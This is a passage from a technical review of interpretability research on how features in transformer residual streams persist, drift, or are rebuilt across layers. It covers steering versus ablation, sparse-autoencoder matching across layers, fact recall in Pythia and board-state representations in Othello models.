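For the restored feature, this is 8 − ¼ × 8 = 6. In a linear network, then, a steering experiment (one that adds a feature to change behaviour) can predict the effect of a removal when combined with a normal run. The steering experiment gives P, and the normal run gives the two values. Knowing only that the steering worked is not enough to predict the effect.

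A researcher can keep adding a feature until the behaviour changes, but removal succeeds only if it leaves nothing behind, and it can take away only what is present at that layer. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this asymmetry as a reason to prefer steering. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, which the paper attributes to other features and other tokens carrying the same information. This redundancy makes removal partial but does not stop an added signal from having an effect, so steering is a sensitive way to find out what a feature can do.

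Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change the model's output meaningfully, because setting it to zero was not enough. They suspect that their edits capture the relevant mechanisms incompletely.

In the linear model, setting the parallel feature to −4 after layer 2 brings its final value to zero, because the later layers add 4. The restored feature must be set to −24, three times its normal size with the opposite sign. The next layer raises it to −8 and the last one to 0. A reader at the end receives the same value as if the feature were absent, but readers after layers 2 and 3 receive a strong signal for the opposite. That signal may change the behaviour, and the researcher would not have learned what happens without the feature.

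Swapping values between real texts avoids such extremes and allows a direct test of the linear model. The test exchanges the feature's value after layer m between a text with the property and a text without it. If P is the same for both texts, one final value rises by P times the difference between the swapped values, and the other falls by the same amount. Installing the feature and removing it should therefore change the outcome by the same fraction of the natural difference between the texts.

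In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) measured these two shares for three representations. Two were directions that separate names a model recognises from names it does not. They edited these at layer 15, at the name's last token, and measured whether the model declined to answer a question about the name. The third was a set of 147 features for whether a subject is singular or plural, which they edited at six places in the small model Pythia-70M.

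| Representation | Share installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown name, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known or unknown name, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Singular or plural subject, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Of the three results, only Pythia's fits the prediction. Later writes that respond linearly cannot explain the gap between installation and removal in Llama, because they would weaken both equally, so something must respond differently to installation than to removal.

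A threshold would be enough to make installing a feature and removing it give different results. Suppose the parallel feature has a final value of 8 on French text and 0 on English text, and swapping the values after layer 2 gives 4 in both cases. If the behaviour occurs whenever the final value is at least 3, installing the feature succeeds completely and removing it fails completely. If the threshold is 5, installing fails completely and removing succeeds completely. The first pattern resembles Llama's and the second Gemma's, although the feature is the same at both thresholds.

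Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same contrast with logic gates. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour, restoring one brings it back but breaking one does nothing. If the behaviour needs both, breaking one stops it but restoring one does not help. Che and Li also mention that later components might compensate for the edit, and their data do not show which explanation is right. The outcome measures also differ, since a model either declines a question or answers it, whereas for Pythia they measured a continuous difference between the scores of two verb forms.

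Steering outside the natural range widens the gap further. Che and Li also tested a published SAE feature in Gemma that is active on unknown names. The published method adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream and raised the rate of declining to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature at the name's last token to a high but natural value changed the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it there to the level the steering reaches raised the rate by 12 points. So part of the published effect depends on values that the feature never took in their data.

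### Copies at other tokens

The linear model follows one token position, but attention can copy a feature to others. An incoming copy doesn't depend on the feature's value at the receiving position, so it is an independent write and belongs in bₖ. A feature can therefore be carried at every position it occupies and still return after being removed from one, because attention copies it in again from another.

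Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found copies of this kind. In GPT-2 small, attention heads collect sentiment from words such as "horrible" and "hated" and write it to a neutral word, the last "movie" in the prompt. Later heads read it from there as well as from the original words. In a separate test on real film reviews, removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so an edit limited to emotional words would have missed a large part of what the model used, at least after the commas had received their copies.

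An edit to the original word prevents the copy only if it is made at a layer before attention reads that word. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traced one such copy in a model that takes images and text, by swapping the whole vector at one text token and one layer. It followed a pointer to the answer, which responded to swaps at the word for a shape around layer 20, in 36% of cases. The effect then faded because attention heads had already read that word. At a later colon, swaps worked from layer 23 to layer 29, succeeding in 79% of cases at the best layer. A researcher who tested only the shape word at layer 25 would wrongly conclude that the model was not using the pointer.

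Che and Li's results for refusal show that an edit in one place can miss much of a direction's effect. Setting a refusal direction to its typical refusing value at one layer and token raised refusals by 29 percentage points, but setting it to its typical answering value there lowered them by only 6. Removing the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. Because this last edit covered both more layers and more tokens, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to later writes and how much to copies elsewhere.

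### Directions that change or have company

A removal along a fixed direction also becomes partial if the feature's direction drifts with depth. Suppose the feature has value a along d, but the edit removes a direction u, and the cosine similarity between the two (their dot product, if both have length one) is c. The edit takes away a·c along u. What remains along d is

a·(1 − c²)

Removing the component along u leaves 36% of the feature if u's cosine similarity with the feature's direction is 0.8, and 75% if it is 0.5. These figures apply immediately after the edit, before later layers change anything. Repeating the removal does not help, since nothing is left along u. Adding along u raises the feature by only the cosine similarity times the amount added, but a researcher can compensate by adding more.

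An added vector also changes form as it passes through the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured the shifts that fixed steering vectors caused in later layers. In the next layer, the shifts were nearly uniform, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. They became less aligned in the layers after that, though the similarity never fell below 0.3 and rose again towards the end. A single pass-through number describes such a change well over a layer or two, but less well over many layers.

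Even a well-chosen direction may not be the only one that carries a feature. When an MLP relays a feature along a new direction, the old copy usually stays in the stream, so later layers can still read or relay it after the new one is removed. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested how thorough such removals are, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Jiang removed the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, even after Jiang removed all the directions that the first probe used. When Jiang kept removing directions until the quantity was no longer readable, some representations that had looked unimportant turned out to account for most of the performance on the task.

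This failure differs from the earlier ones because the edit does not fully remove the quantity even from the layer it acts on. A small change in behaviour after a removal may therefore mean either that the network does not need the quantity or that the edit left some of it in place.

Later layers can also compute a restoring write from other directions in the stream. In Ouro, another network that repeats its layers, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* removed one concept's direction during the second loop only. All 42 test answers survived, because later loops derived the direction again. When a ten-dimensional subspace that best reconstructed the state was removed instead, only 6 survived. In the linear model's terms, bₖ depended on other directions in the same stream as well as on the text, and the wider edit removed those directions too. A wider edit also removes more that is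 unrelated to the concept, so Jiang compared each removal with removing random subspaces of the same dimension.

### How far the linear model can be trusted

The model assumes that each later write is a straight-line function of the feature's value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested an assumption of this form in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements true or false, and in each of them one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set those neurons to a series of values, from normal, through the midpoint between true and false, to the value for the opposite verdict. At each step they measured how much individual later components, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict. They then fitted

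contribution = own + γ × signal

Here "own" corresponds to b, and γ to g. These terms match only in form, because they measured effects on the verdict rather than writes along a single feature direction.

Lines fitted to each component's contribution at three signal values predicted its contribution at two others with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these and positive for 16, though the selection of components affects that ratio. A negative slope means that the component already opposes the signal in a normal run, and removing the signal removes that opposition. The restored case works in the same way, with a constant 4 and a response that normally cancels it. Within the tested range, the straight lines are evidence against the alternative, in which a component stays inactive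 until the signal falls below some level. A small test edit would reveal nothing about how such a component responds to full removal.

Beyond that range the responses levelled off. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains why they must do so eventually. If a researcher adds α·v to the stream at one layer, the final vector is

original vector at that layer + α·v + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that later layers write. Each entry of R(α) stays below a fixed limit however large α becomes, because every block normalises its input. The linear model has no such limit. If someone adds 800 to the restored feature after layer 2, it predicts that only 200 of this will reach the end. In a network with bounded writes, later layers can cancel only a fixed amount, so nearly all of a large enough addition gets through. Strong steering can thus overwhelm the same restoring writes that would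 undo a removal.

Because blocks normalise a stream that grows with depth, later readers also receive less of an old write. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a network must therefore keep amplifying old information so that later layers can read it. Suppose the stream's length doubles at each of the four layers. The amplified feature's values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 then reach the readers as four equal signals, so its surviving shares become 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, matching those of the carried feature in the earlier table. The carried feature now reaches the readers with relative strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Removing it after layer 3 leaves 80% of its effect instead of 50%, because the early readers received most of the signal.

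Real streams grow more slowly than this, and later readers can compensate with larger weights. But the example shows that the surviving share depends on the readers as well as on the writes. To predict it for a trained network, researchers need to know how later layers respond to the edit, which blocks use the feature, and how much of it each one receives.

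## Do features in trained models ride along unchanged?

In a plain residual sum, a feature keeps its value until some block writes along its direction. If blocks rarely do that, a feature that becomes active at a token should stay active there through the remaining layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) expected this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, but they often found features active at only one layer for a given token.

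### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers, treating the vector at each layer as a separate training example. Each feature therefore has the same direction throughout the model, but its strength can differ from layer to layer. They mainly used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Results for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were similar.

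Most features were active at several layers over ten million tokens, but at only one layer on a single prompt. This is possible because a feature may be active at layer 4 on one word and at layer 9 on another. Lawson and colleagues measured this variation by computing the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by how strongly the feature was active there. Over all tokens, the average feature's variance was 54–88% of the variance for all features together, so features ranged over much of the model's depth. Within one token, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens.

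In a deep model, those percentages still allow features to stay active for short runs of layers. A feature that is equally active at w consecutive layers has a variance of (w² − 1)/12. With 24 layers, the variance for all features together is about 48. If one feature's variance over all tokens is 70% of that, or 34, then 10% of 34 corresponds to a run of about six layers, and 1% to a run of about two. So the ratio is strong evidence against features that usually stay on to the end. The evidence that most features are active at only one layer comes from plots of their activity on an example sentence.

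Lawson and colleagues attribute the result to representation drift, meaning that the model represents the same information differently at different depths, and add that the growing size of the changes between layers may contribute. To test for drift, they used tuned lenses, which are linear maps (plus a constant) that other researchers had trained to convert each layer's vector into the final layer's format. If drift were the obstacle, converting the vectors first should make features stay active across more layers. The spread within a token rose slightly, but the spread over all tokens fell to 37–41%, and the overall result did not change.

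That test can correct only some kinds of drift. A single map per layer can undo a rotation of the whole stream, but it can't give every feature its own correction when there are more features than dimensions. A tuned lens is also trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so training does little to align features that don't affect the next word.

A feature could also switch off in this dictionary without any drift. The dictionary rescales each vector to a standard size and keeps only the 32 strongest features. As the stream grows, a feature with a constant raw value shrinks relative to the rest, and the dictionary drops it once 32 others are stronger, even though later blocks could still read it.

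### Counterparts in the next layer

Other researchers have trained or reused a separate dictionary for each layer and looked for matching features across layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer. They recorded every feature's strength on 10 million tokens and counted a feature as passed through if it correlated at 0.95 or higher with some feature in the next layer. They compared descriptions of feature pairs and set the cutoff where the pairs seemed to mean the same thing.

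One feature for the word "panic" had a counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues describe such cases as fairly common, but more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart this close, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. Some features became narrower in later layers. For example, a layer-2 feature was active on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 was specific to court evidence.

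A feature without a counterpart in the next layer's dictionary might still be in the stream if that dictionary had failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for such features in the reconstruction error, the part of the next layer's vector that its dictionary could not reconstruct. They found no sign of them along their old directions and concluded that the features probably no longer existed. But if the next dictionary reconstructs an old feature as a sum of several others, nothing of it remains in the error, although later blocks can still read it. The check would also miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

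Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features in Gemma 2 2B using only the dictionaries' weights. After adjusting for the growth of the stream, they paired the features of two layers one to one to minimize the total squared difference between their weights. This method gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so they had a language model judge whether the partners' descriptions meant the same thing. For features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

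Before the tenth layer, almost no partners had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, because the average number of features active at once varied widely across these layers, from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3. When they chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer's vector much better.

They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the vector at one layer, replaced each active feature with its partner, and decoded the result as the next layer's vector. From layer 10 onwards, this barely affected the model's predictions, but passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching did about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that neighbouring layers have similar vectors, but weak evidence that individual matches are correct.

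### Same direction or same inputs?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods use different criteria for treating two features as the same. A multi-layer SAE matches features by their direction, while a crosscoder matches them by the inputs they respond to. If a "French" feature changes direction between layers but still responds to the same texts, a multi-layer SAE has to represent this as one feature switching off and another switching on.

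Comparing two features' directions has the same bias as the multi-layer SAE, and correlating their strengths has the same bias as the crosscoder. The table applies both criteria to four possible changes.

| What happens to "French" at the next layer | Judged by direction | Judged by inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Persists | Persists |
| It moves to a new direction | Ends | Persists |
| It keeps its direction but responds only to legal French | Persists | Ends |
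| It splits into two features with the old direction, each for half the texts | Persists twice | Ends |

The two criteria, direction and when features are active, can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. This holds for two dictionaries at the same place in a model, even if both reconstruct the vectors there perfectly.

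Their analysis of splitting also shows how strict a correlation cutoff of 0.95 is. Suppose a feature splits into two that share its direction and each account for half of its squared activation. Its similarity to each part is √½, or about 0.71, on a measure close to correlation for rarely active features. Balcells and colleagues would therefore count the original feature as having disappeared. One part would need about 90% of the original's squared activation to pass their cutoff, since 0.95² is roughly 0.90.

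Direction is also a poor guide to whether one feature depends on another. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied one layer of Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a feature in the stream and a feature in the MLP's output together predicted a feature after the layer, then removed the MLP feature to see whether the predicted one changed. A search by direction would have missed 88.0% of the 38,125 cases with a strong effect, because neither the stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the predicted feature. In a partial test on Gemma-3-4B, the share was 53.6%.

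Many of these cases are probably new features computed from old ones, and a new feature has no reason to share a direction with the old ones. The result therefore does not show that persistent features usually change direction. But low similarity is not evidence that the later feature is independent of the earlier one.

### How a carried feature can drift

Crosscoders let researchers measure drift directly. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all layers of an 18-layer model and followed each feature's direction through the layers. Most directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. The amount of drift varied widely between features. One feature kept a fairly steady direction for as long as it was strong, while another lasted through the whole model with a rapidly changing direction. Lindsey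 and colleagues take this as a sign that the residual stream does not just passively carry these features.

Their experiment on a single MLP, described earlier, suggests a mechanism. If many MLPs relay features along new directions, as that one seemed to, each feature's overall direction will gradually turn.

A feature's direction could change across layers even if none of the original write is lost. Suppose the feature starts as a vector of length 1, and each later MLP adds a component of length 0.3 at right angles to the original vector and all earlier additions. After k layers, the feature's cosine similarity with its original direction is 1/√(1 + 0.09k).

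| Layers after the first write | 1 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original direction | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The similarity between neighbouring layers never falls below 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.7, comparing adjacent layers would always find the feature, but comparing across 12 layers would miss it. The original write stays at full size throughout, so a block that reads only the original direction receives the same raw value at every layer.

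This kind of drift means that later layers have added something, but their additions could depend either on the original write or only on the words, as in parallel build-up.

### Turnover in a model of cells

The lowest figures for persistence come from a transformer trained on biology instead of language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) mainly studies Geneformer, an 18-layer model that receives a cell's genes ordered by activity. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE with 4,608 features on each layer and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. By this measure, 2–3% of features matched one in the adjacent layer. The table gives the number of layer-0 features with a match at various later layers.

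| Later layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-0 features with a match | 114 | 93 | 67 | 25 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

By this measure, 98.2% of layer-0 features last for three layers or fewer. Of these short-lived features, 59.6% correspond to a known biological category such as a pathway, compared with 3.7% of the longer-lived ones. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer.

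Comparing features by the inputs that activate them gives nearly the opposite result. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of Geneformer's features had a partner five or six layers later that was active at the same positions more than eight times as often as chance would predict. For the average feature, the best partner was active at the same positions about 100 times as often as chance would predict. This test is lenient, because each feature had thousands of possible partners and the best one may be a related feature instead of the same one. Still, the direction test doesn't establish that features are "rebuilt at every layer", since features that had only changed direction would give the same low match rate.

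Geneformer's design may contribute to such changes. It follows BERT, which normalises the stream itself after each addition and multiplies every dimension by a learned factor. A feature's direction can therefore change even if no block writes anything related to it.

### How much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries?

Two SAEs can learn different features even when they are trained on the same layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. In an MLP of Pythia 160M, only 42% of features had a close match in the other SAE, and for a larger SAE in Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so they weren't just noise.

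Figures can be higher for the residual stream. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the cutoff for a match. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the others or hardly any. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

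The unstable features covered a reproducible subspace, even though the features themselves were not reproducible. The dictionaries had largely divided the same region of the stream into different features. Comparing feature by feature can therefore make information look lost when only its division into features has changed.

These figures provide a baseline for comparisons between layers. If retraining a dictionary on one layer recovers 75% of its features, a model that changed nothing between layers would also give a match rate of about 75%. An observed rate of 60% would therefore mean that roughly 80% of features had persisted (60 divided by 75). The same correction raises Geneformer's 2.5% to about 3%, or to about 8% if we use the 30% found in Llama as the baseline. So if Geneformer's dictionaries are about as stable as those for language models, differences between training runs explain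 very little of the turnover.

Kendiukhov's dictionaries may be much less stable across seeds than Paulo and Belrose's. Kendiukhov trained each dictionary on one million positions, with five passes over the data, and reports no comparison between seeds. Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens and found that longer training increases the overlap between seeds. They also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, so the smaller size of Kendiukhov's would make them more stable.

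The layer-0 counts add to the doubt. Moving up one layer eliminates 97.5% of possible matches, but the next three layers reduce the number that remain by only 41%. This could happen if dictionaries trained on the same layer share few features and the model changes slowly. It could also happen if the model kept a small group of features for many layers and replaced the rest at once. Training a second dictionary on layer 0 would help distinguish these explanations.

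Using the same seed for every dictionary can also make persistence look too high. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma dictionaries used by Balagansky and colleagues started from the same seed. They think the positive results probably depend on this. A shared seed removes arbitrary differences between dictionaries, which makes real persistence easier to see, but traces of the starting weights could also produce matches between unrelated features. The five-layer estimate is more credible than one based on weights alone because comparing descriptions partly guards against these false matches.

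None of this explains the result for multi-layer SAEs, because they have only one dictionary. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of features with similar directions, so the dictionary contains few near-copies of a feature for use at different layers.

### Models that do not simply add

All the language models in these studies add every layer's output to a single residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, the large open models from 2026 described earlier, do not, which changes what happens to a feature by default.

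DeepSeek-V4 mixes several parallel streams at every step. Suppose there are two streams, and each step replaces 10% of each with 10% of the other. A feature with a value of 8 in the first stream and 0 in the second has values of 7.2 and 0.8 after one step, and about 4.4 and 3.6 after ten. The total is still 8, and no block has written anything along the feature's direction. The feature would appear to fade in a dictionary trained on the first stream, grow in one trained on the second, and be carried unchanged in one trained on their sum.

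In Kimi K3, each layer applies its own weights to the earlier layers' outputs. A feature in a dictionary trained on the layers' inputs could therefore switch on and off from layer to layer, even though the output that contains it never changed. Lawson and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary models, but for a different reason.

Such a design also changes the effect of an edit. Each layer collects the earlier outputs again, so removing a carried feature from the input to layer 10 doesn't change the stored output, and layer 11 can still read the feature from it. To remove the feature for all later layers, a researcher would have to edit the stored output.

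## Which features are known to be put together over several layers?

A layer's attention block or MLP can strengthen a feature that was already present before that layer. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) looked for such additions throughout a model. Their method suggests where a feature came from, but provides little evidence about whether one contribution depended on another. More detailed studies of athletes' sports and of a board game come closer to showing this.

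### Where a layer's features come from

Laptev and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, using dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output of every layer. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they looked in the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output, and found the feature in each with the most similar direction. They then sorted the features by which of these three similarities were high.

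| Similar feature in the stream before the layer | Similar feature in the attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried over |
| Yes | Yes | Processed by the layer |
| No | Yes | Newborn |
| No | No | Unexplained |

One feature that Laptev and colleagues traced concerns particle physics. At layer 17, its cosine similarity was 0.48 with a feature in the incoming stream and 0.79 with an MLP feature about gauge theories. They think the MLP added this more theoretical meaning to an existing feature, so they count the layer 17 feature as processed.

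Laptev and colleagues also ran Gemma on four kinds of text and recorded which of the matched features were active together. In layers 0 to 5, the origins of many features were unclear. The mix of origins was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After that, more and more features had an active match only in the incoming stream, and after layer 18, features with a match only in the MLP output became rarer. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features and carry more old ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, but with many more matches in the attention output. The researchers suspect that the attention dictionaries they trained for Gemma were not very good.

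Two results limit what this sorting can show. Across all layers of Gemma, the largest group was features with no active match. The same feature could also fall into different groups on different tokens, so the groups describe single occurrences of a feature better than they describe the feature itself.

### Removing one source at a time

To test whether the matches were causes, Laptev and colleagues removed them at single tokens and measured how much the later feature weakened. Removing the most similar feature had a larger effect than removing a random one of the five most similar, so similarity gives some information about causation. Removing one match had less effect when other matches were also active, and the researchers usually had to remove all the active matches to switch the later feature off.

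We would expect this if the contributions add up, but it doesn't show whether they are independent. As in the linear model, removing the incoming feature would also remove the MLP's contribution if the MLP only amplifies that feature, but not if it works in parallel.

The experiment gives some evidence that blocks amplify features already in the stream. When a feature had matches both in the incoming stream and in a block's output, removing the match in the stream often switched off the match in the output, so at least some blocks were reading the feature they added to. But the matches missed a lot. In many cases, a feature without any active match was about as likely to stay on as to switch off.

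### Steering at several layers

Laptev and colleagues then used the matches to keep Gemma from writing about scientific concepts. They started with ten features, such as one for dark matter, and traced them through the layers to collect related features. Gemma continued a single prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and another language model, GPT-4o mini, rated how scientific and coherent the text was. Editing the features in all layers from 0 up to a chosen layer scored better than editing them in one layer, and both scored better than editing only the ten original features. When the researchers promoted a theme instead, editing across layers usually strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

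A theme is not a single feature, so the suppression test doesn't show that each feature was built up over several layers. The model might write "dark matter" at layer 5 and "quantum theory" at layer 12, and carry both unchanged. An edit at layer 5 would miss the second, and an edit at layer 12 would come after seven layers had already been able to read the first. Accumulated edits can remove each one as it appears, but they also remove more features in total. The test covered only one theme and one prompt.

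A more basic limitation is that cosine similarity compares directions, not values. A "processed" feature could be the result of parallel build-up or amplification. A "newborn" feature could be an old one that the MLP has relayed along a new direction, and multi-layer SAEs can also mistake such a feature for a new one. The search also misses sources that point in other directions, which Droste and colleagues found to be common.

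### Recalling an athlete's sport

In the series *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could name correctly.

They disabled parts of the model and found a fairly simple path from name to sport. Attention in layers 0 and 1 collects the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turn the name into a sport, and attention heads from layer 16 onwards pass the sport to the end of the prompt. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The readout was still 85% accurate when they applied it right after layer 6, without the text before the name or any attention after layer 1.

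The MLPs have real work to do, because what they receive is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname. Any linear readout f of such sums must satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If it gives high basketball scores to the two real players, it must also give a high score to at least one of the mixed-up names. The model needs something like an AND of the two names for each athlete.

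Google DeepMind's team tested whether the five layers share this work in the simplest way, parallel build-up, in which each neuron computes its own AND directly from the names and no MLP depends on another's output. They cut the connections between pairs of MLPs by replacing the earlier MLP's contribution to the later MLP's input with its average over many inputs. The earlier MLP's output still reached the attention heads that read the sport, so any drop in performance had to come from cutting the connection between the two MLPs. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from the layer-2 MLP.

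This is good evidence that the later MLPs rely on the earlier ones, but the dependence could be trivial. Suppose the layer-2 MLP always doubles the surname's vector, and the later MLPs have learned to work with the doubled vector. Cutting the connection would then disrupt the later MLPs, even though layer 2 had computed nothing about the athlete.

A second test addresses this problem by measuring where the ANDs arise. For any quantity in the model, such as a neuron's activation, the team calculated

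value for Michael Jordan − average for other Jordans − average for other Michaels + average for everyone else

This "non-linear excess" is zero if the first name and surname contribute separately. It is 1 for a perfect AND and −1 for a perfect OR. The team compared the excess in each neuron's input with the excess after its activation function. Neurons that directly affected the sport added a median of only about 23% of the excess themselves. Most of the AND was already in the input, so earlier MLPs must have computed it.

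Even this doesn't show what the earlier MLPs had computed. They might already have computed the sport, in which case the later neurons amplify it. Or the computation might be multi-step, with the earlier MLPs computing some other combination of the names and the later neurons turning that into a sport. The team also warns that the test involved many subjective choices.

One neuron in layer 5 seems to combine amplification with a lookup of its own. A random baseball player activates it more than a random other athlete 89% of the time (an AUC of 89%). Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron's input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.46, so it partly boosts baseball information that is already there.

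The team then removed three baseball-related directions from the neuron's input, and its AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%. This resembles a removal at a single layer, and it suggests that the neuron would write much of "plays baseball" back into the stream if that feature had just been removed. The neuron may be using the athlete's name, or it may be reading other copies of the baseball information that the three directions don't cover.

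The team favored a two-stage explanation in which early MLPs give each full name a distinctive code, unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later MLPs look up the sport from that code. The pure form of this explanation is false, because it implies that the sport is unreadable until the lookup begins. Probes instead read the sport increasingly well from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The evidence rules out purely parallel layers, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining work is amplification and how much is a sequence of different steps. Either way, knowledge editing, which changes facts stored in a model's weights, can't assume that a single MLP holds the whole fact.

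### The board in Othello models

Board games make it easier to specify which variable a model should represent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer to predict legal moves in Othello from a list of the moves so far. Players flip an opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The model is never given the board, but Li and colleagues could recover the state of each square from the model's activations using small nonlinear networks.

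Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. These labels depend on whose turn it is, so they swap after every move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also trained a second probe to detect whether the latest move had flipped a disc. The table gives the first probe's accuracy and the second probe's F1 score.

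| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, yours or empty (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Just flipped (F1, %) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The model builds part of the board state almost entirely in its first layer, rather than gradually. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there, and the first layer's attention heads can collect this from the list of moves. A probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before those heads and 98.9% accurate right after them, so later layers could simply carry this information. The owner of a disc is harder to work out because it can change many times, which would explain why the overall accuracy keeps rising until about layer 5.

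Later studies support the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven language models they trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that probe accuracy is nearly constant at layers 5 to 7 of an 8-layer model (99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43%). According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work had found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper models. So one layer can be enough to represent the board, but more layers improve the representation.

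Probe accuracy alone can't distinguish parallel build-up from amplification. Edits to the board state tell us more.

### Why the Othello edits covered several layers

Li and colleagues wanted the model to play as if one disc had a different colour. They expected an edit at only one layer to fail because later layers would bring in information from unedited board representations. So they edited the last token's vector at one layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited the vector there too, and repeated this through the final layer.

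The best version of the edit covered five layers. An error was either a legal move on the altered board that was missing from the model's top predictions or an illegal move that appeared among them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that could never occur in a real game.

In one example, the probe read the new colour after the first edit, but the next layer changed it back. After further edits, later layers no longer changed it back.

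The correction could come from parallel build-up, where the layer's normal write outweighs the edit, or from a restoring write, where the layer writes more because the edited disc doesn't fit the moves. The probe would output the old colour in both cases.

It is also unclear why the later layers stopped correcting the disc's colour. They may have read the new colour and used it, or they may have had little left to add, since probe accuracy hardly changes near the end of the model.

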